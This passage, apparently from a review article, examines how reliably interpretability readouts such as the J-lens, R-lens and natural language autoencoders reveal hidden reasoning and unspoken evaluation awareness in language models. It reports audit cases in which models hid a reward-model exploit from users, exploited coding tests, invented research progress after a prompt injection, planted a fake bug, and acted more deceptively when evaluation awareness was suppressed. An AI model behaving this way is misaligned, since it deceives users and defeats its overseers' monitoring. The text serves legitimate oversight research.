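Some of this success came from the judge's own knowledge. For DeepSeek V3 on questions that add two facts, the judge found both numbers 82% of the time, but the two highest-ranked numbers were the right ones in only 35% of cases. When the researchers replaced the right numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still got both right 39% of the time. It must have inferred them from other words in the list, such as the names of elements. This control shows that the judge sometimes fills in missing numbers, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that it selects from what is in the list.

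The systems of equations provide cleaner evidence, because the variables have meaningless names and the numbers are random. In these problems, the intermediate value was among DeepSeek V3's two highest-ranked numbers 82% of the time, and the judge added almost nothing.

### Would larger models and longer training hide the steps?

The latent reasoning models in these experiments are small, with at most about a billion parameters, and they learned from written solutions. A larger model trained longer, with rewards only for correct answers, might develop vectors that have little to do with words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the readable steps may result from training on written solutions.

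Their comparison of model sizes is inconclusive. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times as large, reduced the share of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed it by at most 8 for CODI. Yet CODI's vectors looked less like words on Llama, where it took about 5,000 tokens to account for 90% of the logit lens's probability, compared with typically ten or fewer in the other three models. The highest-ranked whole number was still usually an intermediate result, so vectors can look less like words and remain partly readable.

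Solutions to longer problems were harder to read from the vectors, even in the smallest models. With Coconut on GPT-2, the share of correct answers whose vectors contained a complete solution fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones. With CODI, it fell from 85% to 20%. Aswal and colleagues also cite a report that scaling up latent reasoning can make the vectors more alike and move them away from those that represent words.

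Different training can also make a model use its vectors more. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch, even those that first learned to write out their steps, needed their latent vectors and kept several candidate answers in them at once, unlike models that started from ordinary pretraining.

The researchers could still follow the candidates from one vector to the next, though the puzzles had a short list of possible answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say it is unclear whether the result holds for models with more than two layers.

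The filler experiments are the best evidence that size alone doesn't make a model's steps unreadable. Simple readouts worked on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. They also worked on Kimi K2.5, which had further training to reason in writing. But all three models learned to work with words, and nobody trained them to compute over filler dots. Nothing in particular pushed their activations away from the vocabulary, so these results are little evidence of whether the readouts would work on a model that spends most of its training reasoning in vectors.

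Testing that would require a large latent reasoning model trained without written solutions, with saved versions from throughout training. Jin and colleagues tracked how much the vectors influenced the answers, but not how readable they were. If the vectors became unreadable while patching them still changed the answers, these readouts could no longer recover the steps. If the vectors also lost their influence, the model would probably be computing the answer another way.

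## How reliable are internal readouts when nobody knows the answer in advance?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. For example, they asked a question about Dallas whose answer depends on Texas, then checked whether "Texas" appeared in the readout. Someone trying to find out why a model ignored a search result has no such word to look for, so they have to read whatever the activations contain and decide which parts matter.

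### Reading thousands of words

A J-lens readout ranks words at every token and layer. Suppose an investigator reads the top ten words in 30 layers for a response of 200 tokens. That makes

200 × 30 × 10 = 60,000 words

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the investigator finds 20 of them suspicious, such as "fake" and "secret", then even random words would produce

60,000 × 20 / 100,000 = 12 matches

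Real readouts aren't random, so innocent matches may be more common than chance would predict. For example, a model reading a detective story is likely to represent "secret" because the word fits the story. Matches also cluster across layers, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. The same word in ten neighbouring layers is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Hindsight is another problem, because an investigator who reads first and explains afterwards can fit a story to almost any list of words. One who predicts "Texas" in advance can be proved wrong by its absence. Even a consistent result can be hard to interpret. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept usually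 appeared in the readout anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of these trials, but never when they told the model to think about the concept. They tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure, but the word could be a reaction to the instruction.

A readout can also leave out a step, as the J-lens did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of line lengths. Researchers noticed the gap because they already knew the model needed that information. In an open-ended investigation, they might not know what the model needs, so they could miss such a gap.

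### Why most alarms could be false

If the behaviour is rare, even an accurate readout produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 responses, and the model is hiding a plan in 20 of them. The readout flags 90% of the responses with a hidden plan and 5% of the others:

| | Hidden plan | No hidden plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
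| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The probability that a flagged response contains a hidden plan is

18 / 517 ≈ 3.5%

A second method with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would also flag about 16 of the 18 real cases the first method flagged and 25 of the first method's 499 false alarms, so 39% of the cases flagged by both would be real. But if both methods mistake fiction for deception, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

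Real audits can involve similarly rare cases. Gurnee and colleagues looked for unspoken evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a grading model had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. The researchers then scored positions by how strongly the J-lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. The score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance.

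That would still be too inaccurate for judging single positions. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that caught 80% of the 198 would also catch about 26% of the other positions, or roughly 24,000. The 0.853 also measures how well two readouts agree, and nobody knows whether the model had recognised a test at any of these positions.

The score is more convincing for comparing groups. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to resemble real use, the average score fell on all 11 sets of tests, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

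### Testing readouts against a known label

What a model says can mislead researchers about whether it has recognised a test, so they need another way to tell. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test situations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of them, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%.

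To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to discuss the test or the symbol in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the symbol meant.

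The table gives AUROC scores just before the model began reasoning. WildChat contains real users' conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two sets were designed for studying evaluation awareness:

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's J-lens score | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Best J-lens score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
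| Best probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

No method was reliable on all four sets, even though three of the rows show the version that did best. Anthropic's score was close to chance overall. The BBH results are also hard to generalise from, because each prompt in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol almost perfectly.

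The symbol is an imperfect label. The model used it on nearly every multiple-choice question in MMLU but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so it mostly marked prompts that looked like exams. When the model was told it wasn't being tested, the rate fell below 1% on every set, so the symbol did depend on the idea of a test. Readouts built on the original Qwen may also fit the retrained version poorly. Still, Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting in several respects, since the model relied on obvious cues.

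### The J-lens on other models

A replication by a self-described beginner found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, a task that should have suited it better.

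These next-token scores are weak evidence of whether a lens can find intermediate steps, because a lens that correctly showed "Texas" would score badly if the next token was "Austin". Nobody tested whether either lens could find an intermediate step. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Leaving more of the early tokens out of the J-lens's average improved its typical rank in early layers up to 20-fold, so extreme activations at those tokens had probably distorted the average. Nanda's team left out the first four tokens for a similar reason.

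The replication also showed that scoring lenses by rank can mislead, because common tokens often rank well regardless of what the activation contains. A simplified J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, but its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler.

On Minerva-7B, the J-lens was slightly better than the logit lens at finding answers that the model represented internally but didn't give. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the J-lens found such answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21, between 61% and 94% of the way through the model.

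The R-lens, which *U-Space* (2026) credits to Blank and colleagues, is an attempt to read the early layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Calculating a Jacobian means working backwards through the layers, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens simplifies this calculation without changing the model's forward pass. For example, many MLPs use the function SiLU(z) = z × s(z), where s(z) lies between 0 and 1. Its true slope and the one the R-lens uses are

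true slope = s(z) + z × s(z) × (1 − s(z))

R-lens slope = s(z)

The R-lens also treats the rescaling of the residual stream as constant, and splits the credit equally when an MLP multiplies two signals together.

The R-lens found known intermediates more often than the J-lens on every model tested except the smallest ones, where it had no advantage. Its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

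These results suggest that the early layers contain concepts that the J-lens misses. They don't show that the model needs "Japan" so early, because it may recall Japan whenever it reads about sushi. In a test with 30 two-hop questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate did reduce accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction on nearly all the models. But the researchers knew the intermediates in advance here too, so the test doesn't measure how often a sensible-looking word would mislead an investigator.

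### Pictures of flags

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the J-lens to models that process both images and text. At first, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top of the readout for almost every picture. Subtracting the average activation for other pictures removed most of these words and made the objects in the picture easier to identify.

The researchers also tested interventions on 40 multi-hop questions about flags. In one, they showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked it to name the administrative division containing the country's capital. When they replaced the part of the activations that represented Canada with the corresponding part from a run with the Greek flag, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". A swap from Denmark to Jamaica failed on a question asking for the code of an airport serving the capital.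 The model answered "SIN" instead of Jamaica's "KIN".

Replacing up to 25 directions per country worked better than replacing only those for the country's name or its variants. Replacing the capital's directions as well improved the results further. The new values came from a run where the model was answering about the other country, so they may have carried some information about that answer. Huang and Wang did exclude the answer's own tokens when selecting directions.

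The top words in a readout can omit directions that contribute heavily to reconstructing the activation. For the Canadian flag, "maple" and the fragment ".c" were among the five directions that contributed most, but they ranked 116th and 865th in the readout, so someone reading only the top 25 words would have seen neither.

Information outside the J-space is harder still to find. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, then inserted each part into the model's activations. The model named the concept 80% of the time when given the J-space part, but never when given the remainder. The remainder still made the concept's word more likely, and an NLA could read it. Because the researcher inserted these concepts, the result doesn't show how often natural reasoning takes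 place outside the J-space.

### What readouts found in audits

Investigators have still used the J-lens to find possible explanations that they might otherwise have missed. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The agent returned fake results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and releasing unsafe models. Opus ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead.

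The J-lens readout inside the made-up results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues concluded that Opus had recognised a prompt injection, an attack that plants misleading text or instructions in material a model reads. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is very impressed by this case because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation. But Gurnee and colleagues don't report removing these words to see whether Opus then mentioned the results. The readout also doesn't explain why Opus invented progress instead of reporting the attack.

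In another case, other researchers had trained a model to get high scores from a flawed reward model, which scores answers during training. The trained model had learned about certain biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had learned to satisfy them without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues checked the top 25 words of the readout at the start of its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even for prompts like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the readout of a similar model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the model with it.

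The researchers knew the hidden objective when they chose which two words to count. Most of the other top words were ordinary ones like "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor would have had to recognise the two important ones. Comparing the two models would help, but a real audit may not have a version without the flaw. Nanda also warns that training a model to have one artificial flaw can make it think about that subject all the time, which would make the flaw easier to find than a natural one.

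In a third model, which had learned to exploit coding tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about such exploits and before any reinforcement learning, so some of them may have come from the subject of the documents. On requests unrelated to coding, the J-lens showed no sign of the problem.

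### Giving the readouts to an auditing agent

Gurnee and colleagues also compared three tools by having an AI auditor, Opus 4.6, use them to assess 18 claims about what the model was thinking in six transcripts. The auditor could apply the J-lens, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or an NLA at any token it chose. Another model gave each assessment up to ten points, half for the right conclusion and half for the evidence.

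With the J-lens, the auditor did modestly better than with the SAE on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched the NLA on four of the six transcripts but did much worse on the other two:

| Transcript | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives an even number, which a reward function favours, when asked for an odd one | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Model answers an English message in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

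In the Russian case, one claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka, the first cue. The J-lens showed no Russian words that early, so the auditor rejected the claim. The auditor lost points for this because the researchers had taken the answer key from earlier work with NLAs. The J-lens may have missed a real representation, or the NLA's output may have been wrong.

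This comparison is also easier than an open-ended investigation, because the auditor received the claims it had to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data.

### From a suggestion to a test

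Nanda thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. He expects many false positives, some from the method and some from people misreading it, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a particular investigation. If the J-lens showed signs of evaluation awareness that the model hadn't mentioned, he would become moderately more confident that the model had recognised the test.

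His team's work on Qwen 3.6 27B shows how an unexpected readout can lead to a test. The team noticed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the readouts after some lines of poetry. The tokens seemed to appear when the type of text was unclear, and they were much less common when the team added text that explained it. The team then found them in readouts for crossword clues, puns and gibberish, but much less often in those for Wikipedia articles.

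Next, the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens. Qwen became less likely to recognise puns and to continue poems in rhyme. For instance, it answered the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of the benefits of eggs. The results are preliminary because the team chose prompts where the tokens were prominent, simply removing the tokens had little effect, and pushing a model's activations can also damage it in other ways. Still, the team went beyond finding a plausible meaning for some words by testing whether the tokens affected the model's behaviour.

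### Readouts in system cards

In 2026, Anthropic used internal readouts mainly as supporting evidence in its system cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, summarises the models' alignment using a behavioural audit, monitoring of their use inside the company and outside testing. The analyses of internal activations come later, in a part on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

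Anthropic seems to have given more weight to evidence from activations in another system card, which includes a review of the alignment assessment by a Mythos model. The review listed three issues that had received the most attention inside the company. One was that suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. That finding came from changing the activations and observing what the model did, so it didn't depend on interpreting a readout alone.

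Anthropic has also used NLAs to check whether a model behaved well in a test because it suspected it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a blackmail test in which Claude behaved well without mentioning any such suspicion. The NLA's description of Claude's activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, NLAs indicated evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

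A constant false-alarm rate can't explain that difference. But an NLA might respond to the style of benchmark problems even when the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. The 26% figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that the benchmark reflects normal use, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how often Claude recognises that it is being tested.

### Using readouts with the written reasoning

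Nanda sees the J-lens as a complement and backup to monitoring the chain of thought. As models become able to do more in one forward pass, they may need to write down less of what matters. They may also become better at controlling what they write. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models it has tested, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

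Written reasoning can state how ideas are related, while a J-lens readout can show an idea that the model hasn't written down. In one audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a real bug in some software and decided to plant one. The readout contained "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. An investigator who saw those words could determine whether the model had planted a bug by checking the code, without relying on the readout.
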